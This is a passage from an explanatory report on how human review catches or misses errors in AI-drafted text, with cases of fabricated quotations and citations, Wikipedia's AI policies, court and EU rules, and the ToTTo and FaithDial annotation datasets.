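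A quick check would have missed some of these. A search for Broussard's words could have turned up the interview and appeared to confirm the quotation. McIntyre said that the ideas attributed to him were consistent with his work, so a checker who knew his work would have had no reason to be suspicious. Catching all four requires comparing each quotation word for word with the cited source.

Fact-checkers have often skipped that comparison, as Kyle Orland pointed out in a critical article for Ars Technica, because they assume that an author copied a direct quotation from its source. That is usually true of human authors, who may drop a word or note the wrong page but seldom invent a whole sentence by accident. A checker with limited time could therefore concentrate on statistics and on claims in the author's own words. But a language model generates the words inside quotation marks in the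 same way as all the others, so the marks no longer show that the words were copied. They may even make an error more likely to survive editing, because an editor who would rewrite an odd sentence of the author's will leave a quotation alone.

Rosenbaum denies that AI wrote the book. He says he used it to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. In a somewhat broader statement in May, he said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in "research, writing and editing". He says that he and his editors caught the obvious fabrications, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but that AI tools altered some quotations during editing and the altered versions read well enough to go unnoticed.

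If that is right, the order of work was part of the problem. In the seed-text workflow, a person works on the text after the machine. Here, a machine would have changed text that people had written and perhaps already checked, so any earlier check would have missed the changes. Rosenbaum told Ars Technica that he had marked claims that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. A quotation that a chatbot reworded while polishing a paragraph would not have been marked. This explanation fits McIntyre's half-genuine quotation better than Barrett's two, which she says bear no relation to her book.

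His critics think the explanation misses the point. Futurism's *Amateur Hour* replied that invented quotations are a well-known risk of AI, and that someone writing a book on this subject should have done more checking. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) also treated failing to check the AI's output as worse than using AI. Rosenbaum accepts that he should have caught the errors, so he and his critics now disagree largely about how much blame the AI companies share.

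The number of tracked changes is a poor measure of how much checking took place. A tracked change records that someone altered the text, as the edits by SumTime's forecasters did, and most editing concerns structure and style. Literary Hub's *Big Lies Need Even Bigger Fact Checking* notes that book publishers have long avoided requiring journalistic fact-checks beyond copy-editing and a legal review. Magazines often check more. Wired said its fact-checkers had verified every quotation in the excerpt it published from the book, but that doesn't show whether they removed any false ones or the excerpt had none.

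Newsrooms have also published quotes fabricated by AI. Ars Technica withdrew an article, co-written by Orland, that falsely quoted a man named Scott Shambaugh, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site already had a rule against publishing unlabelled AI material. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that The New York Times attributed words to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that he had never said and that came from an AI-generated summary of his views.

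### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how large organisations were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

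GPTZero, a company known for software that detects machine-written text, alleged that AI had invented the material. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, describes GPTZero's review of the report's 45 citations. *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives the results. Only five citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 used the names of real organisations or articles but changed the titles and added invented details, and 12 were too vague to tell whether the source existed. GPTZero also estimated that about half of the report's claims were invented or attributed to the wrong company.

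The organisations disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG had said that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' bookings by itself, but Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do this. UBS rejected KPMG's description of AI agents at work in its investment advice and risk management. The Swiss railway SBB denied that its passengers were planning journeys with AI tools that minimise their carbon footprint.

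GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding AI errors, but these denials don't depend on its software. They establish that the claims were false, but not that AI produced them, since a person in a hurry can also garble a reference. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) reported only that the firm had "apparently" used AI to source parts of the report. GPTZero attributes the errors to an AI search tool that followed its instructions too literally and produced examples of autonomous agents where none existed. This would fit Suzgun and colleagues' finding that chatbots often accept a false premise in a question. A chatbot asked for ten airlines and banks that use AI agents may list ten even if fewer exist.

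It is unclear from the published text who was meant to check it, or whether that person missed the problems in the references or never looked at them. Looking up the references would not have taken long. At three minutes each, the time Lijo assumed for one lookup, a reviewer could have tried all 45 in two and a quarter hours and found the altered titles. This would only have been a first step, since a source that exists may not support the claim.

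The report was available for about eight months, and InternetUA reports that some of its false claims had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. An editor who checks a later draft by asking a chatbot or searching the web could find KPMG's claim about Emirates and take it as confirmation. The error would also be in the text that developers collect for training, and people who check that data would find a respectable source that supports it.

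Reports from PwC, which like KPMG is one of the four firms, also contained hallucinations. The Financial Times and other publications confirmed them, according to TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*.

### A corrected brief in Delaware

Unlike most documents, court filings have a reader whose job is to find fault with them. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and misstated the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened next.

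The lawyer who signed the brief, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and had used it to help draft and shorten the arguments. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or going over the citations again after their review. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had taken its training in AI ethics.

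A day after the complaint, Rollo acknowledged that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected brief. It no longer had quotation marks around the invented sentences, but it still described the cases inaccurately.

Removing the quotation marks from an invented quotation does not make the claim true. Suppose an article says that the town's leaflet calls the stone bridge "the oldest in the county", and the leaflet contains nothing of the kind. Without the quotation marks, the article still falsely claims that the leaflet calls the bridge the oldest in the county. Anyone checking a legal citation has to establish that the case exists, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the lawyer's point. The cases in the brief were real, so they would have passed the first and easiest check. The correction dealt only with the second. The third takes longest,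 because someone has to read and understand the decision, and it matters most to the judge.

Rollo argued that the authorities were real and that the defendants should have spoken to him before going to the court. Months later the judge, Lori W. Will, rejected the second argument and ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She excused the firm because of its policy and training. By then, Rollo's clients had won the fee dispute despite the false descriptions.

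Masnick, writing for the technology blog Techdirt in June 2026, reported another correction that left errors behind. Lawyers for an American campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, had replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them. A complaint about specific errors is better treated as evidence that nobody checked the rest of the text than as a full list of what needs fixing.

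Explanations given after a failure need checking too, because most of what outsiders know about how a text was reviewed comes from people with a reputation to protect. In his first letter to the court, Rollo blamed an oversight during the paralegal's check, though he later accepted full responsibility. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who explained invented quotations by saying he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that they came from an AI tool. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour to the court.

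### Why most published failures give no failure rate

These cases show how errors get past reviewers, but not how often. Tobitt's list of AI mistakes in journalism, for example, collects the main known cases and invites readers to send in others. A list of 50 failures from one year would mean a failure rate of 10% if publishers had used 500 reviewed drafts that year, and 0.001% if they had used five million.

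Reports of published errors leave out the mistakes that editors caught, such as a false quotation removed before publication, so they make human review look worse than it is. They also leave out published errors that no reader has noticed, which has the opposite effect. How many go unnoticed depends on who is reading. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up every case in a brief, but nobody has a similar incentive to check a routine company newsletter.

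Journalists also favour a good story, and irony helps to explain the coverage of a book about truth that contained fabricated quotations, a report promoting AI that contained apparent AI errors, and a faulty brief from the head of an AI subcommittee. The same errors in a product manual would probably have received no coverage.

Even a rise in the number of failures is hard to interpret, because lawyers also appear to be using AI more. Brinsa cites a Stanford study of civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If the number of complaints stayed the same and lawyers checked as well as before, faulty AI-assisted complaints would still become six or seven times as common. The estimate is uncertain because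 software can't reliably recognise machine-written legal text. On one sample, changing a single setting raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%, so the researchers calibrated their estimates on filings known to contain hallucinations.

CNET's 53% is a real rate because the audit covered all 77 articles, not only those that had drawn complaints. It is still an unreliable guide to other publishers. CNET did the audit because Futurism had found serious errors, and a publisher whose articles had passed the same scrutiny would have had no reason to audit the rest in public. The one published rate therefore probably comes from a worse than average case. The drafts also came from a 2022 program, and current models make fewer factual errors. However, CNET's true rate may be higher than 53%, because its own staff did the audit and may have missed some errors a second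 time.

In GPTZero's review, 40 of the 45 citations were faulty or too vague to check, but this rate comes from a single document that someone had already chosen to investigate.

### Errors in news that people wrote

CNET's spokesperson told Futurism that "humans make mistakes, too", but CNET published no audit of similar explainers written without AI. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show whether the machine-drafted articles were worse, or by how much.

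Newspaper corrections are a partial substitute, because they show which kinds of error editors miss in text written by people. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) categorizes 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. The table combines a few of the paper's categories.

| What was wrong | Corrections | Example of the error |
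|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organisation | 57 | Washington State instead of Oregon |
| Related or opposite term | 32 | Sales instead of operating profit |
| Whole phrase | 30 | "Imposed sanctions on Deloitte" instead of "criticised KPMG" |
| Number, with the right number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
| Date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Japanese characters with the same sound | 23 | The wrong spelling of the surname Honda |
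| Number of digits | 15 | Two tons instead of 20,000 |
| Unit or period | 11 | Per barrel instead of per gallon |
| Other word | 9 | "Proposed" instead of "expected to propose" |
| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st" instead of "November 1st" |

Wrong characters, digits and units account for 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. Iwamoto and colleagues looked for the same three kinds of error in 620 false answers from language models and found one instance. The models usually replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, or replaced a number with one of the same length.

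This difference matters to an editor who relies on experience. Two tons of steel a year sounds wrong for a factory even to someone who doesn't know the true figure, but a machine's wrong number is likely to be about the right size. The comparison is rough, though. The 620 answers were to short questions, not full articles, and researchers had deliberately induced 375 of them. Corrections also cover only the errors that someone reported, so they are selected in the same way as the scandals, and they give no rate per article.

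None of the Nikkei categories is for invented quotations or sources, the main problem in *The Future of Truth* and the Delaware brief. The whole-phrase errors could include a few, but such inventions clearly weren't common enough to need their own category. Human authors also mislead readers in other ways. New Scientist (2024) points to unsupported claims and dubious statistics in well-known nonfiction, including Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*. A checker would have to read the underlying research to find those.

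Language models working from memory aren't yet a good substitute for an editor at catching ordinary slips either. Iwamoto and colleagues altered words and numbers in Nikkei articles to imitate common types of error, then asked language models to mark the errors without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52%.

Some of CNET's errors resemble Nikkei's more than Rosenbaum's. Calling a balance "earnings" is much like printing "sales" for "operating profit", and incomplete company names and transposed numbers are familiar newsroom errors. CNET's editors had expanded the drafts as well as corrected them, so they may have introduced some of these errors. A publisher that kept every draft could check whether each error it later corrected was already in the draft.

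## How Wikipedia, courts and the EU treat human review

Institutions that handle a lot of text need to decide in advance whether a human check makes a machine-written draft acceptable. English Wikipedia used to accept most checked drafts but now refuses nearly all of them. Courts accept them but hold the lawyer who signs responsible for the checking. The European Union (EU) requires a label on some machine-written text but lets publishers omit it if a human has checked the text.

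### Wikipedia's first rule, against unreviewed text

The volunteers who write Wikipedia settle its rules by discussion, and they normally debate for seven days before deleting an article. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, could delete some machine-written articles at once. According to heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, an article had to contain either wording that a chatbot addresses to its user or a plainly false source. Wording such as "Here is your article about…" suggests that whoever posted the text hadn't read it. A false source could be a book that doesn't exist or a paper about beetles cited in an article on computer science.

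The policy targeted unreviewed machine-written text rather than all machine-written text. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, from the editors who find and remove such text, says that anyone adding a model's output should review it first. By November 2025 a short guideline also barred editors from using language models to create articles from scratch, though they could still add a machine-written paragraph to an existing article if they had checked it.

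### An audit of suspected AI articles

Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, tested whether contributors were doing that checking and described the audit in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026). Staff ran 3,078 new articles from the organisation's programmes through Pangram, which detects machine-written text. It flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

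Only 7% of the 178 articles, about 12, cited sources that didn't exist. But more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for information it didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

The August policy would have missed most of these articles because their sources were real. Wiki Education found that most of the text its staff later removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading.

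A sentence that fails verification doesn't match its source but may still be true. The audit also can't show how much worse the flagged articles were than others, because staff didn't give the other 2,900 the same review. Ordinary articles have faults too. According to heise, a German newspaper checked 1,000 randomly chosen German entries and found outdated information in about 20% of them and false information in almost as many.

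Pangram may also have missed drafts that someone had checked and thoroughly rewritten. So the audit is good evidence about text people paste in with little checking, but weak evidence about drafts a careful editor has compared with the sources.

### Why editors stopped accepting checked drafts

On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 to prohibit language models from generating or rewriting article content, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Much of their argument concerned how long checking takes. Wiki Education had found that repairing the flagged articles took far longer than writing them probably had, and that its staff could have researched and written the articles in less time than they spent verifying them. Someone checking a model's draft has to work out where each fact came from, which a person writing from sources already knows, and the cited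 source may not be the right one.

The gap widens when software also posts the text. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, pointed out that such a program can work 24 hours a day. If a bot posted one paragraph a minute, 15 to 30 people working at the speed of Wang and colleagues' annotators would have to check without a break to keep up.

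Wikipedia also differs from a hospital or a newsroom in who has to check the drafts. A newsroom that saves time on drafting pays its own editors to check the results, whereas on Wikipedia the person who posts a draft saves time and other volunteers check it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models calls this a breach of an informal social contract, under which editors put enough work into their contributions that nobody has to clean up after them.

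Editors made two exceptions. One lets them ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. Adair quoted the rule as allowing "refinements", but four days later Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower version allowing only "basic copyedits". Both versions included a warning that a model may change the meaning of a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. Rosenbaum blames the same kind of change for some of the false quotations in his book.

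The second exception is for translating articles from other editions of Wikipedia. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that editors must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources. Here a human check makes machine-written text acceptable, perhaps because the checker has a complete original to compare it with, but the check can still fail. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors in AI translations and how one organisation responded by having a second model compare the translation with the original, in addition to human verification.

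### Objections to the ban

A ban also excludes accurate text. An editor who checks every sentence of a draft against its source may no longer use the draft, even if the result is better than what they would have written alone. Supporters of the ban can reply that other volunteers can't see how carefully someone checked, so they would have to repeat the work before trusting the text. But that argument supports requiring evidence of checking as much as it supports a ban.

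Wikipedia editors are more divided than the English vote suggests. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* reports that the German edition passed its ban in February 2026 by 208 votes to 108, with about a third of voters opposed. Some English editors want a stricter rule, including David Lovett, a veteran editor quoted by Adair, who supports the spirit of the present one.

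It is also hard to prove who used a model. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article they had largely written themselves. This is one person's account of an unresolved dispute, but false accusations are a real risk because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models therefore requires more than stylistic signs before anyone punishes an editor, and recommends checking whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies. That check involves reading the sources, and the ban was meant to spare editors this slow work.

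### Making the person who wants the text check it

Editors have since found another way to reduce the work of checking. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, if an editor has a history of AI use and meets certain other conditions, volunteers may remove a series of that editor's contributions without reviewing each one. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first review the content and its sources closely, rework it where necessary and take responsibility for it. Removing text is now about as quick as generating it, but accurate passages will disappear if nobody volunteers to check them.

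In *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education explains that when Pangram flags text in a live article as machine-written, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it. If the contributor can do this, the text may return. The flag only prompts a check, so an honest writer whose work is wrongly flagged loses some time but can get the text restored. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and that text gets no extra check.

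### Courts and the lawyer's signature

A lawyer has to sign a brief whether or not a machine wrote it, so courts don't need to know how it was written. In US federal civil cases, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than language models. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to.

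A judge who finds a breach can penalize the lawyer by ordering them to pay the court, pay some of the other side's costs or take a step such as further training. The penalty must be no more than is needed to deter a repeat. The law firm normally shares responsibility. Before asking for a penalty under the rule, the other side must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A judge can also act without being asked.

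Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who read every case and made an understandable mistake about one of them may have complied, even though the error reached the court. A lawyer who cited an invented case will find it harder to argue that the inquiry was reasonable, since looking up a case takes minutes. The rule is therefore clearest for the errors that are easiest to catch, and less clear when a brief misdescribes a real case, as in the corrected Delaware brief.

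In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments or established legal publishers' databases. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI, which the court compared with relying on a trainee's work. Naming the sources matters because a lawyer who asks a second chatbot to confirm a citation may get the same error again.

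The court listed penalties that include a public reprimand, an order to pay costs, referral to the lawyer's regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also found that written guidance for lawyers had not been enough alone. The heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure that lawyers comply, and judges in later cases can ask what those steps were. A firm could give a good answer by describing its procedures, without knowing how many false citations its lawyers miss.

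### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to disclose when it has used AI to generate or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation need not disclose this if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Certain uses in law enforcement are also exempt.

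The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act and giving the makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not propose changing the date for this duty. Organisations that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

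The Act doesn't define human review. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, dealt with it mainly through record-keeping. Publishers relying on the exception would record who held editorial responsibility, when someone reviewed and approved the text, which version they approved, and what staff and procedures they used. This was a consultation draft, with the final version due in mid-2026, so it is better evidence of the drafters' thinking than of a settled standard.

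Such records would have shown whether anyone had approved the text of KPMG's report, and who, but not whether that person had opened any of the 45 references. CNET could probably have met both conditions for its finance articles, since editors had worked on every one and CNET was responsible for publishing them. The rule would then have required no label, although more than half the articles needed corrections. A publisher that skipped review could legally print the same errors if it disclosed the use of AI.

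The exception makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has taken responsibility for the text, but less sense if it is meant as a guide to accuracy. If reviewers catch as few errors as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, most of the 40-claim drafts in the earlier example will still contain an error after review, yet all of them could be published without the label.

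### What responsibility does to checking

Making someone responsible can still improve checking, because it gives them a reason to spend time on it. In Lijo's model, that incentive depends heavily on whether anyone notices the errors that remain. In the earlier example, a missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes, and an editor who bears that whole loss should check whenever more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

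If the editor loses the 600 minutes only when a reader notices the error, and readers notice one in ten, the expected loss from a missed error falls to 60 minutes and the threshold for checking rises to 10%. An editor who considered only their own time would then gain nothing by checking, even if one draft in ten contained an error. Most editors also care about their readers and their reputation, so they will probably check more often than this, but the incentive is weak wherever errors usually go unnoticed.

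Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check a brief before signing it than publishers have to check a newsletter, because opposing lawyers are likely to check the brief too. Under Article 50(4), a publisher can lose the exception for failing to review a text, but not simply for missing an error in it. Publishers therefore have an incentive to have a review process and be able to prove it, but a quick, careless review may satisfy an inspector as well as a slow one.

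None of these rules by itself measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. That would require counting the errors in a text before and after review, and a judge or regulator normally sees only the finished version. Wiki Education's audit counted the faults in published articles but did not establish what their authors had already corrected. Under its newer procedure, Wiki Education could measure this share if staff checked a random sample of flagged passages against their sources before asking contributors to confirm the claims, and then counted how many of the unsupported claims the contributors caught.

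## Two datasets corrected by hand

Two research teams had annotators revise thousands of training examples by hand. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contains revised sentences about tables, and *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) contains revised replies in conversations. Both datasets are older than ChatGPT, and the models trained on them were tiny by 2026 standards. They are still worth studying in detail because both teams recorded each step of the work and then measured the errors their annotators left.

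### Revising a Wikipedia sentence for ToTTo

In the ToTTo dataset, short for "table-to-text", a model has to describe selected cells of a Wikipedia table in one sentence. Google's researchers built it partly to find out where hallucinations come from. *ToTTo*, Google's announcement of the dataset (Parikh and Wang, 2021), gives the example of a model that described the Belgian footballer Constant Vanden Stock as an American figure skater. The example comes from an older dataset, Wikibio, in which many of the human-written texts contain facts that aren't in their sources, so it was hard to tell whether mistakes like this came from the data or from the model.

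For ToTTo, software first collected tables and sentences that seemed to belong together, for instance because both contained the same unusual number. These matches were rough. One paired a table of the German sprinter Gabriele Becker's international races with a sentence from the Wikipedia article about her. According to the sentence, she won the German under-23 title over 100 metres and "was selected to run" at the 1995 World Championships, both individually and in the relay. Annotators then worked through five steps:

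1. Check that the table is readable. Annotators accepted 99.5% of tables.
2. Highlight the cells that support the sentence. Here the annotator marked cells supporting the year, the championships, the individual race and the relay.
3. Delete every phrase that the table doesn't support. The under-23 title went, and so did the selection, which left "she at the 1995 World Championships in both individually and in the relay".
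4. Replace a pronoun or other unclear phrase with a name, and repair the grammar. "She" became "Gabriele Becker", and the annotator supplied the verb "competed".
5. Pass the sentence to a second annotator, who corrects any remaining slips in grammar. Here this meant removing a stray "in".

The result was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." The deleted claim about the title was probably true, but the annotator removed it because the table covered only international competitions and a model couldn't have learned the claim from it.

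The table supported something in only 69.7% of the candidate pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. Deletion changed 85.3% of sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Adding names and making repairs raised the average to 17.4. For training, the researchers started with 191,693 candidate pairs and kept 131,849. To make the test harder, they then removed 11,088 pairs whose tables had unusual headings that also appeared in the development or test sets, which left 120,761 training examples.

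### How far the annotators agreed

Three annotators worked on each example in the development and test sets. On the development set, all three highlighted exactly the same cells 73.74% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.856, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators agreed 99.38% of the time on whether a table was readable, but the kappa for that judgment was only 0.646, because people who call nearly every table readable will usually agree by chance.

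Agreement on wording is harder to measure, since two annotators can write different sentences that are equally faithful. Parikh and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. Annotators' versions scored 82.19 against each other after deletion, 72.56 after the replacement of pronouns and 68.98 in their final form. The original and final sentences scored only 43.17 against each other, so the annotators had changed Wikipedia's wording a lot, in broadly similar ways. They often disagreed about verbs. For example, a row in a results table clearly supports "competed", but it is less clear whether it supports "was selected".

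### Faithful examples, unfaithful models

The researchers trained several models on the revised sentences and had people judge 500 outputs from each of the best two. A sentence counted as faithful only if the table or one of the human-written references supported everything in it. By this standard, the judges rated 93.6% of the annotators' own sentences faithful, compared with 76.2% of those from the best model.

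The human figure implies a residual error rate of 6.4%, although Parikh and colleagues describe the sentences in ToTTo as "completely faithful to the source". Some of these apparent errors may be judges' mistakes. If the training sentences have the same error rate, about 7,700 of them still contain something their table doesn't support.

The model's rate of unfaithful sentences, 23.8%, was nearly four times as high, so imitating errors in the training data can't explain most of them. The model wrote that Western Province had won a 1939 rugby match 17–6, when it had lost by that score. It also gave a motorcycle season eight races instead of six. To get that number right, it would have had to count rows, which it could hardly do because its input contained only the highlighted cells and their headings. The researchers had tried using the whole table, but the output was worse.

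ToTTo therefore showed that faithful training sentences weren't enough to make those models faithful. The researchers didn't train a model on the unrevised sentences for comparison, so the paper doesn't show how much the revision helped.

### Errors in the other half of the example

ToTTo's annotators rewrote the sentences but left the Wikipedia tables unchanged. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, examined what two fine-tuned models wrote about 754 of ToTTo's political tables. They found factual errors in 17% of one model's sentences and 11% of the other's, and traced many of these errors to the input.

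One table gave the result of a 1996 election that Eleanor Holmes Norton won with 90% of the vote. The annotator had highlighted her name and her opponent's share of 7.54%, but not Norton's share. Another model, Llama 2-13B, wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and made up a figure of 22.38% for her opponent. When the researchers added the missing cells, it got both figures right. Other tables put several candidates' names, parties and votes into one cell, or used a plus or minus sign as a column heading.

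Correcting the inputs by hand reduced the two fine-tuned models' errors by 62% and 57% across 210 cases. On 40 of the hardest cases, it reduced the errors of two Llama 2 models by 52% and 76%. These figures overstate the likely effect across the whole dataset, because the researchers chose cases in which a model had already made an error. With corrected inputs, the models also left out more of the information in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues didn't correct the training tables because it would have taken too long, so nobody knows how much training on corrected tables would help.

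A human annotator sees the whole table, but the model sees only the highlighted cells. The annotator can therefore correctly confirm a figure from a cell that nobody highlighted. Training on a sentence with that figure rewards the model for stating a number it hasn't been given, so curators need to check each sentence against exactly what the model will receive.

### Rewriting a conversation about surfing

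FaithDial began as Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between pairs of people. One person, the seeker, wanted to learn about a topic, and the other, the wizard, had a short extract from Wikipedia to draw on. Developers trained chatbots to imitate the wizard, but the people playing the wizard also talked about themselves.

In one conversation, the seeker wanted to learn to surf, was terrified of sharks and asked whether the wizard surfed. The wizard's extract defined surfing as riding a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The wizard replied that they absolutely loved to surf. That may have been true of the person, but a chatbot that imitates the reply will claim a hobby it can't have. FaithDial's annotator rewrote the reply so that the wizard says it is a bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes how surfers ride a wave.

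The seeker's next question, which asked where the wizard liked to surf, no longer made sense after the new reply, so the annotator changed it to ask whether there were waves outside the ocean. According to the next extract, surfable waves occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. The original wizard had mentioned a hidden cove nearby and had written "Pacific ocean", though the extract said only "ocean". The annotator removed both details and answered the new question with lakes and rivers.

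Dziri and colleagues define a reply as faithful if it must be true whenever the extract is true. Taken literally, this would rule out "I'm just your virtual bot", because a definition of surfing doesn't establish who is speaking. The annotators' instructions were more practical. Annotators had to replace unsupported information with supported information, paraphrase the extract instead of copying it, and have the wizard admit ignorance when the extract didn't contain the answer. They also had to add substance to empty replies such as "That's nice" and make unhelpful replies respond to the seeker.

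The audit of Wizard of Wikipedia found hallucinations in 71.4% of the wizard's replies and rated 20.9% faithful. The rest were empty or unhelpful. Annotators edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies (21,447 in all) and 28.1% of the seeker's lines. The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations. It includes all the eligible conversations from the original validation and test sets but only 44% of those from the training set, because the budget ran out.

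### Checks on the annotators, and the errors that remained

Dziri and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Candidates had to pass a 20-question test and then complete a pilot round. The researchers then emailed people about their mistakes and removed those whose work was poor. They ran several trial rounds over a period of months. The ten workers who remained for the main task earned about $17 to $18 an hour. Each day a linguistics student reviewed about ten tasks from each worker and rejected bad ones, and workers who repeated mistakes lost access. Software also blocked replies that copied from the extract.

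Three new workers checked 500 edited replies for remaining hallucinations and, by majority vote, found them in 5.6%. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 4% and 8%, so the corrected conversations contain roughly 1,000 to 2,000 wizard replies with hallucinations.

The rate also depends on how closely the judges read. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students reassess 227 replies from FaithDial and three similar datasets, splitting each reply into single claims before judging it. The students disagreed with the original labels on 60 replies, or 26.4%. Of these, 52 had been marked as supported but contained something the students found unverifiable. Thirty-four of those contained an unsupported or contradicted fact, while the other 18 contained only opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The published figures combine all four datasets,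 so they don't give a corrected rate for FaithDial, but they suggest that people who judge a reply as a whole overlook some of its claims.

### Models trained on the old and new conversations

With FaithDial, unlike ToTTo, researchers could train the same model on the original and corrected versions and compare the results. Dziri and colleagues had already found that models could amplify the errors in the original conversations. For the comparison, they used T5, a language model from Google, and had three people judge each of 200 replies from every version.

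| How T5 was trained | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% |
| Original conversations, ignoring examples it predicted badly | 42.5% |
| FaithDial | 23.2% |
| Original conversations, then FaithDial | 20.9% |
| FaithDial, plus practice at telling faithful replies from unfaithful ones | 19.9% |

The correction more than halved the rate, although FaithDial is only about a third the size of the original dataset. Judges also rated the replies as more cooperative (up from 2.97 to 3.63 on a four-point scale) and more engaging (up from 1.72 to 2.33).

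The hallucination rates were almost the same on the original test conversations as on the edited ones, so FaithDial's advantage does not seem to come from annotators having edited the test set too. On the originals, the rate was 48.0% for the model trained on the old data and 24.2% for the one trained on the new. FaithDial also helped on two other collections of conversations. The model trained on it hallucinated in 41.0% of replies on TopicalChat and 48.4% on CMU-DoG, compared with 71.4% and 68.4% for models trained on each collection's own data. Judges found its replies slightly less cooperative in both.

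In both this dataset and ToTTo, about 6% of the corrected texts were still unfaithful, as was nearly a quarter of what an ordinary model wrote after training on them. The tasks and judges were different, so the similarity is partly luck, but both models made errors about four times as often as the people they learned from. Kalai and Vempala know of no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, so this gap was probably a weakness of the models of the time. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the usual tests of faithfulness, such as summarisation, are now less difficult for many advanced models.

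### A checker trained on the corrections

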